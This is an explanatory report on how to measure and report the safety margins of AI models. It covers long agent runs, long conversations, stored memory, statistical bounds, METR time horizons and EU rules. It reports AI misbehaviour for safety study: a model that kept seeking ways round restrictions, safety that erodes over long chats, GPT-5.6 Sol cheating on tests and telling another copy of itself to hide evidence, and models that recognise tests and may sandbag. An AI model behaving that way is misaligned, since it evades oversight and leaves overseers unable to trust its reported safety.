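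Tools can extend a model's ability further. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it execute its own code, and Astra wrote programs to solve mazes and predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize attributed those results to the model and its tools together. Safety also depends on both. A model that gives bad advice about a bank transfer is less dangerous than one with permission to make the transfer.

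### Longer running time

An *agent* is a model that can take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching files or running programs. The longer it works, the more chances it has to do something harmful. If the chance of a harmful action were one in 1,000 each hour, the chance of at least one over 100 hours would be about 9.5 per cent. This assumes that the hourly risk does not rise as the agent works.

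OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models usually stopped. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long runs.

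Long tasks can also get past a safeguard that checks one action at a time, because each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI's account supports the claim that long runs bring new failures, but it gives no failure rates for runs of different lengths, so it can't be used to estimate how fast the danger grows.

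### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

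A chatbot computes each reply from its weights and the conversation so far. The weights do not degrade during a conversation, but the accumulated text can gradually overcome the effect of safety training. Starting a new conversation removes that text and restores the original safety margin, unless the model has stored some of the conversation elsewhere.

OpenAI gave no figures, but *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured a decline in safety in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims, and a separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. One aim was to get specialised medical advice that should come from a doctor, and the other concerned building weapons. The long test used 2,500 conversations for each model and aim.

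| Model | Aim | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96 to 49 per cent over the next five replies, then to about 31 per cent over the 45 after that. Most of the loss came early, as in the formula for embrittlement.

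The first reply was a poor guide to later ones. Llama's first replies were all safe, but its share of safe replies ended at 22 per cent for one aim and 44 per cent for the other. The sixth reply was a much better guide, since the six rows were in the same order then as at the fifty-first, and every row fell by a further 16 to 23 points in between. If this held for many more models and requests, a fairly short test could predict behaviour in a very long conversation.

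Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length itself caused the decline. As a conversation continued, the pressure, the accumulated text and the model's own earlier concessions all increased together. The simulated user's messages generally became less overtly harmful while the model's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the history matters as well as the latest message. But a harmless-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful aim. One classifier also produced all the labels, and it may be less accurate on long conversations.

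The content of a conversation can matter more than its length. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the internal activity of three open models when they played hundreds of characters with their activity as ordinary assistants, which gave a scale for how far a model had moved from its usual role. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to that role. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature reliably moved them away from it, and harmful or bizarre replies became more likely. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such behaviour, without making the model less capable, by keeping its internal activity within the normal range.

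Failure may also be sudden. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that models drifted steadily away from the internal patterns associated with refusing, and then abruptly stopped refusing. Similarly, a structure undergoing metal fatigue stays about as strong as new until cracks begin to weaken it. Sudden failure is compatible with the smooth decline in Salmani and Lewis's averages, because an average over thousands of conversations will still fall gradually if each one fails suddenly but at a different point. A developer that only reads the replies may then get very little warning in any one conversation, while measuring internal activity could show the drift earlier.

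### Stored memory

Many assistants now store notes about earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so starting a new conversation no longer returns the system to its original state. Suppose an assistant at a medical practice has stored notes on a diabetic patient. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant may retrieve those notes and include the first patient's details in its reply. This leak can happen without an attack, but it could not have happened on the system's first day, before it had stored any notes.

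Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues tested whether such failures become more common as memory grows in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). They first ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, dating from the period before the American energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated with or without stored memory, partly because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. A graph of failures over time would have made memory look responsible for all of them.

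Researchers froze an AI assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and gave it the same 40 harmless requests each time. They counted an unsafe answer as a failure only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note. In tests set in two fictional offices, designs that searched widely through old notes reached failure rates of about 30 to 50 per cent. A design that used only recent notes stayed at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, however much history the assistant had accumulated.

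These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless requests that had made at least one memory design fail in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests produced lower rates but the same upward trend. For most designs, the trend also remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

In another experiment, agents with access to files and passwords carried out 20 software tasks after the team filled their memories with up to 20,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) of harmless notes. Failures increased with the amount of text in memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10 per cent on one platform and 30 per cent on another, but with only 20 tasks, these rates represent two and six failures.

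Other work confirms that memory can weaken safeguards, but does not show that the effect grows steadily. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases designed to reveal memory problems. The median failure rate was 53 per cent where the model should have kept a stored fact out of an unrelated conversation, and 97 per cent where stored facts could lead it to reinforce the user's biases.

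A developer that switched to summarising the notes might gain safety margin against harmful requests but lose it against leaks and mistakes. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless personal memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the effect was larger in systems with detailed memories than in one that stored abstract notes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that designs that relied on summaries tended to fail more often, because a summary can merge facts about different people. Their result is compatible with the first because it mostly concerns leaks and mistakes.

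*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that such findings do not show how common these problems are in products people use. It recommends separate controls over what a system may write to memory, keep, retrieve and delete, because a passing error can become permanent once the system stores it as a fact.

Some of these controls work at least partly. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that reorganising the stored notes reduced leaks between unrelated subjects by 8 per cent on average across seven models. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the model replies. It caught at least 97 per cent of the failures, but judging by its published scores, around half of its alarms were false.

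### New users, new uses and newly found weaknesses

More people usually gain access to a model after its release. In September 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. Wider use leads to more failures even when the safeguards are no weaker. A safeguard that fails in one conversation in ten million will fail about once every ten days if the model has a million conversations a day, and about ten times a day if it has 100 million.

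New users may also want different things. OpenAI observed in 2025 that, as more people adopted ChatGPT, they had begun to consult it about deeply personal decisions as well as coding and writing. A failure rate measured on programming questions is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in conversations with people in crisis, just as the hospital models built before COVID-19 were less reliable for the patients who came later.

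A larger public also includes more people who will look for weaknesses or find them by accident. A weakness may have been present since the model's release. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, two years before Salmani and Lewis published their results. Anyone who had kept a copy of the weights had the same model that they tested, so their work changed what people knew about the model rather than the model itself. Publishing a weakness can also increase exposure. A developer can respond by adding a filter to a model it runs on its own servers, but not to copies that other people have downloaded.

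### Improved safeguards

Developers can also widen the margin after release. OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one that replaced it on 3 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and achieved a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the new version was over 95 per cent reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. Both versions were called GPT-5 Instant, so a safety figure needs a date as well as a model name.

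Stored notes can improve safety too. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced short summaries of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates with these figures. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent of responses unsafe, or from 60 to 90, which leaves 10 per cent. OpenAI ran the tests itself and used deliberately difficult cases, so the results do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

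### What could play the part of neutron dose?

Neutron dose is a good measure of use because engineers can estimate it for any vessel and predict embrittlement from it once they know the steel's chemistry. The prediction does not depend on the order in which the neutrons arrived. None of the candidate measures of use for AI models meets this standard yet.

| Candidate | Relation with failure so far | Main difficulty |
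|---|---|---|
| Amount of stored memory | Failures rise with memory in most designs when the test requests stay the same | The rise depends on the memory design, the model and the platform |
| Conversation length | Safe replies fall under persistent pressure, steeply at first | Content matters, and nobody has isolated the effect of length |
| Task duration | OpenAI describes new failures on long runs | No published failure rates by duration |
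| Number of updates or training examples | No consistent direction | The training method and content matter more than the number |
| Tools granted | Large jumps in ability are possible | A count treats a calculator and a bank account as equal |
| Number of users | Failures grow in proportion if the failure rate is constant | New users bring new uses, so the rate may change |

The evidence is strongest for stored memory, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test requests fixed and compared each result with the same model without memory. Their shuffling experiment also suggests that, for most memory designs, total exposure matters more than its order, as it does when neutrons damage steel. The memory design could then affect how much damage a given exposure does, as the steel's chemistry does. However, no one has yet shown that a curve fitted to some designs predicts failures in others.

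The pattern for conversation length across six combinations of model and aim is promising but based on very little data. Even the 1988 embrittlement formula, which was based on far more, failed at high doses. Conversation length also starts from zero in each conversation, whereas neutron dose accumulates over the vessel's life. A developer could not treat the total length of a model's conversations as its dose, because a million short conversations would not make the next one any more dangerous. The developer would need to know how many conversations reach each length.

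Developers can test the effects of long use more easily than nuclear operators can. To learn how steel behaves after decades of use, an operator has to leave samples inside a reactor for years. A developer can simulate a conversation of 100 messages or fill an assistant's memory with invented notes in far less time, and can repeat the test on identical copies of the model. It could therefore test much longer conversations and much fuller memories than most users have reached yet.

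Fine-tuning can't usefully be measured as a dose, because its effect on safety depends on more than the number of examples. With the same number of examples, Llama gave 2 per cent unsafe replies after one training method and 75 per cent after another, and ten well-chosen examples could reverse the damage. New tools and harnesses also change a system abruptly. It makes more sense to treat each of these changes as an event that calls for a new test, just as a structural repair to an aircraft calls for a new fatigue assessment.

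## How can the safety margin of an AI model be measured?

Retesting a model after each change is useful only if the developer can turn the results into a margin. This is simplest when the developer has defined what counts as a failure, run a known number of trials and fixed an acceptance limit in advance. The margin for dangerous abilities is harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for the distance between a model and a threshold.

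### From a sample of trials to a margin

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a hypothetical example. A robot's acceptance limit is unsafe action in 1 per cent of episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The robot acted unsafely in 4 of 1,500 episodes before release and in 10 of 2,000 in a later period.

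The later measured rate is 0.5 per cent, but the true rate could be higher if the testers were lucky. They allow for this with an *upper confidence bound*. If the true rate were 0.85 per cent, they would expect 17 unsafe actions in 2,000 episodes and have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing ten or fewer. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so 0.85 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. The remaining margin is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 percentage points.

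| | Before release | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 4 in 1,500 | 10 in 2,000 |
| Best estimate | 0.27% | 0.50% |
| Uncertainty allowance | 0.34 points | 0.35 points |
| Upper bound | 0.61% | 0.85% |
| Remaining margin | 0.39 points | 0.15 points |

The allowance depends heavily on the number of trials. One unsafe action in 200 episodes is also a rate of 0.5 per cent, but the upper bound is 2.35 per cent, so the robot would far exceed its limit. With 100 unsafe actions in 20,000 episodes, the bound is 0.59 per cent and the remaining margin is 0.41 points. A developer can therefore gain margin by testing more, as a nuclear operator can by breaking more samples of steel. The method of calculating the bound has a smaller effect. The Wilson formula, a common approximation, gives 0.83 per cent for the later period instead of 0.85.

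### Rare failures

A model may have a failure rate above zero even if it never fails during a test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 per cent.

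| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

Developers can run many copies of an AI model at once. Three million one-hour tasks would take a single copy 342 years, but 10,000 copies could finish them in under two weeks. Writing three million distinct, realistic tasks is harder than running them.

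The differences matter because the formula assumes independent trials. Yang and colleagues describe 300 robot runs carried out in 15 sessions of 20. Runs in a session share lighting and calibration, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 within sessions, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 103 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 2.9 per cent.

Testers of a chatbot would have the same problem if they wrote 15 harmful requests and reworded each one 20 times. The correlation can be strong. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third, so running one task again often revealed nothing new.

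Safeguards that interrupt trials also make the failure rate harder to bound. Suppose that none of 500 trials ends badly, but a person or a filter interrupts 12 of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent if all 12 would have ended harmlessly, and 3.9 per cent if all 12 would have ended badly. A developer that reports "no failures in 500 trials" should therefore also disclose the 12 interruptions.

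These bounds apply only to requests like those in the sample, so none of them covers an attacker who searches for the one wording in a million that works.

### Telling a change from chance

The fall in the robot's margin from 0.39 to 0.15 points does not prove that the robot became less safe. If the true rate of unsafe actions had stayed the same across all 3,500 episodes, ten or more of the 14 unsafe actions would fall in the later period by chance about 21 per cent of the time.

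To find out whether two rates differ, a developer needs roughly this many trials in each period:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, z₁ sets the chance of a false alarm and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real change. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85. Yang and colleagues use the formula to show that telling a 60 per cent success rate from 70 per cent takes 354 trials per group. The robot's rates are much lower and closer together. If its true rates were 0.27 and 0.5 per cent, the developer would need about 11,000 episodes in each period.

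A developer should not wait for that many before doing anything. The results so far already show that the robot is within its limit by 0.15 points, though they don't settle whether it has changed. If the developer had set an action level of 0.2 points, it would now be due to investigate, even though the fall may be chance.

Frequent checking makes false alarms more common, as it does in the Basel test of bank models. Suppose a developer compares its accumulating data with an old baseline ten times, and raises an alarm whenever a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed, it has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one alarm. Using 1 per cent at each check brings the total back to about 5 per cent. Some statistical methods give bounds that remain valid however often the developer checks, but they are wider.

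A developer can exploit chance by repeating a test until its model passes. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test by luck, but about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests. Deciding on the number of tests in advance and publishing all the results guards against this.

A system's true success rate can change because the mix of work changes, even if the system does not. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot succeeds 98, 95, 86 and 94 per cent of the time in four kinds of situation. At first, 5 per cent of its work is of the hardest kind. When that share rises to 20 per cent, mostly at the expense of the easiest work, the overall success rate falls from 96.2 to 94.25 per cent, below a target of 95, although the robot is as good at each kind of work as before. A developer can see this only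 if it keeps separate figures for each kind.

### Indicators within a safety case

Makers of automated vehicles use safety performance indicators to find which part of a safety argument has stopped being true, which a single failure rate does not show. The same method can also be applied to AI models.

Suppose a developer claims that its email assistant sends a message without the user's approval in at most one task in 10,000. The developer bases this on two other claims: the model attempts it in at most one task in 1,000, and a filter stops nine out of ten attempts. If both are true, 50,000 tasks should produce no more than about 50 attempts and five unapproved emails. Suppose they produce 80 attempts and eight emails instead. The eight emails are weak evidence of a problem, because eight or more would occur about 13 per cent of the time if the average were five. The number of attempts is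 much stronger evidence, since 80 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 times if the average were 50. The filter is working as claimed, but the claim about the model is false. A developer that counted only the emails would probably have missed this.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose linking each claim in a safety case to live measurements of this kind. They argue that a traditional safety case can stay much the same until the next design change, but an AI model's abilities often become apparent only after training, and its risks shift with fine-tuning and new software. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may also update the model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for the old version.

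Yang and colleagues propose recording six things for each safety requirement: who is responsible, the document concerned, the quantity measured, its threshold, the evidence, and the event that makes the evidence expire. The expiry event is the most useful of these for AI models, because many of the changes that affect them are sudden. It could be a new model version, a new tool or a statistically significant drift in results.

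Indicators can also fail to give a warning. Yang and colleagues describe an alarm score that stays at zero until one of its thresholds has been crossed, and they acknowledge that any earlier warning has to come from elsewhere. A score based on an AI system's own confidence could be worse, because the system may make more errors while reporting the same confidence as before, as it does in a theoretical model in Wang and Rachev's *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026). The usual remedy is to send more cases to human reviewers, but their capacity is limited. In the same theoretical model, when the workload and error rate are too high in combination, no policy can keep the system safe without the queue growing endlessly.

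### Dangerous abilities and elicitation

For a dangerous ability, the safety margin is the distance between a cautious estimate of what the model can do and a capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said the model needs stronger safeguards. Developers often publish only which side of the threshold a model is on. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three models in that family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and places all three below "High" in the ability to improve AI. Showing how far below that threshold they are would require a measurement.

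Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone has a suitable scale. A reactor vessel's margin is measured in degrees, which are the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but one point on an AI test is not a fixed amount of ability. Lewis argues that a test may rank two models correctly without showing how much better one is. A model 15 points short of a limit might therefore be years away from it or one small improvement away.

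Tests of ability also tend to underestimate what a model can do. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has the skill, but failing to do so may mean either that it lacks the skill or that the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or confusing instructions. Elicitation is the effort to rule out such faults in the testing, and when it is weak, the safety margin looks larger than it is.

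GPT-6 Astra scored over 30 points higher on puzzle games with a different harness, which shows how large this error can be. A confidence bound covers only chance variation in the sample, not this kind of error, so another 10,000 trials with the poorer harness would only make a developer more confident in the wrong figure.

Before the real test, METR elicits a model's abilities on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a harness and correcting failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each of a larger set of tasks, and checks whether the model cheated and whether it had enough resources to do the work. This process usually takes at least one or two weeks. A more determined team might still have drawn out more ability, so a cautious developer needs an extra allowance for undiscovered ability, though nobody has a formula for how large it should be.

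### METR's time horizons

METR has made the best-known attempt to give AI ability a meaningful unit, which is hours of human work. It pays experts to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *50 per cent time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on half of 12-hour tasks and on 80 per cent of tasks that take about 1.2 hours. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

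On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If the limit were 20 hours, cutting a model's horizon from 15 hours to 12 would increase its margin from five hours to eight, or by 60 per cent, without any change in the model.

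Other choices matter at least as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also found that if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to nine hours, even though its performance would have been better. Fewer failures on short tasks would have made the curve steeper, so it would have crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

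Cheating had an even larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
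| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a developer had set an acceptance limit of 160 hours, roughly a working month, and used the upper end of the interval as its cautious estimate, the first row would give a margin of 120 hours and the other two would give none.

The right row depends on the threshold. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a threshold about research ability, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it could do the work. But finding and exploiting a fault in a computer system is itself a hacking skill, so it should not count as failure for a threshold about cyberattacks. METR's own measurement was inconclusive, so it used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading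 models and could not fully automate AI research.

### The November 2026 update

These tests were running out of tasks that were hard enough. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR had warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model can do almost every task in a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra,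 can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon therefore cannot represent a model's distance from every threshold.

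### Forecasting when a model will reach a threshold

Developers need to know how long the margin will last, because new safeguards take time to build. If the horizon H keeps doubling every D months, the time until it reaches a limit L is:

time = D × log₂(L/H)

With a horizon of 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months and the hypothetical limit of 160 hours, successive new models would reach the limit after two doublings, or 7.2 months. The forecast changes a great deal if the starting point is wrong:

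| Assumption | Horizon now | Time to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 hours | 7.2 months |
| Better elicitation would have doubled the horizon | 80 hours | 3.6 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times higher | 92 hours | 2.9 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times lower | 17 hours | 11.5 months |
| The doubling time is 10 per cent shorter | 40 hours | 6.5 months |

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although people's times vary widely and some people fail the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The pace of progress is therefore much better established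 than any one model's time horizon, but the horizon matters more when a threshold is only a few doublings away.

The formula also assumes that each doubling is as difficult as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation was close to what METR assumes, which is somewhat reassuring about recent models. But there is little evidence about tasks that take people several weeks.

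Progress may speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation inside Anthropic that estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. If time horizons grew faster by the same factor, and the 3.6-month figure did not already reflect this, the 7.2-month forecast would halve to 3.6 months.

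A threshold expressed in words can be passed before anyone has agreed on how to measure it. Mowshowitz quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read the report on Anthropic alongside the company's safety policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". A forecast helps in a case like this only if the developer first decides what measurement would count as crossing the threshold.

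### Test tasks and real work

Critics argue that METR's tasks are too artificial to show what a model can do in practice. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

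OpenAI's figures look modest compared with a time horizon of a working week. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs them. OpenAI cautioned that the figures may also reflect changes in the tasks staff gave the agents as the models improved.

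The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

METR's defence is that many readers misinterpret the time horizon, which is not the length of time a model can work unsupervised. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the original study's main authors wrote that people overstate the precision of the measurements, but that he still believed the core results. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code would be faster, so a "week" of METR's tasks may be much less than a week of an employee's work. METR also reports that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic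 check. Naam credits METR with recognising the gap and working to close it.

Both sets of figures can be right, and which one a developer should use depends on the danger being assessed. Breaking into a computer is much like METR's tasks, because the attacker can tell at once whether it worked and can try again. Poor results at open-ended office work are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do it. Running a long research programme without supervision depends more on judgement, so a margin based on METR's software tasks may be too pessimistic. For a safety limit, it is better to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, but pessimism can still lead a developer to restrict a harmless model.

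### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could behave more safely than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability. Either would make its safety margin look larger than it is.

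Suppose a model fails in 0.5 per cent of trials, but recognises 80 per cent of the trials as tests and never fails in those. All its failures then come from the other 20 per cent, where its failure rate is 2.5 per cent. If it rarely mistakes real users for testers, its failure rate in use will be close to 2.5 per cent, well above the robot's 1 per cent limit. Running more trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

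Testers can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing the written reasoning works only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI had avoided penalising GPT-5.6 Sol for what it wrote in its reasoning, so that the model would have less reason to conceal its intentions, and METR counted this in the company's favour.

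METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR said it could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed, Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in the measured failure rate could therefore mean that the model is safer or that it is better at hiding its failures. METR considers it impossible to tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

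## What must developers of general-purpose AI report about safety margins?

Outsiders can seldom inspect a developer's systems, so they depend heavily on what the developer reports. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most powerful models for details of their safety margins, but lets each developer decide how to measure them. State laws in California and New York require risk summaries and incident reports, but don't require developers to report safety margins.

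### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and some of its rules apply to developers of *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could do harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not mention safety margins.

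*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these duties into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, led the drafting of its safety chapter. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

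A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects such a developer to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. The developer may also get more requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI. So it has no explicit duty to report a safety margin, but the AI Office could ask why it has none. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

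In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. However, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They urge the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

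### What the Code means by a safety margin

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer divides each systemic risk into *tiers*, defined mainly by what a model can do. For hacking, a lower tier might cover models that can break into a poorly defended company network, and a higher tier might cover models that can break into a well-defended one. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer describes the safeguards needed at each tier, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

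That judgement must include a safety margin, which has to be "appropriate" and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, such as gains in ability after the assessment
- the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which people or the model itself may get around, switch off or subvert

The Code's margin is mostly an allowance for uncertainty, like the "margin" in the NRC's embrittlement formula, so a developer that reports a larger margin may have less room left before its limit. It also covers expected gains in ability, whereas the NRC's formula accounts for expected change in a separate term, the shift.

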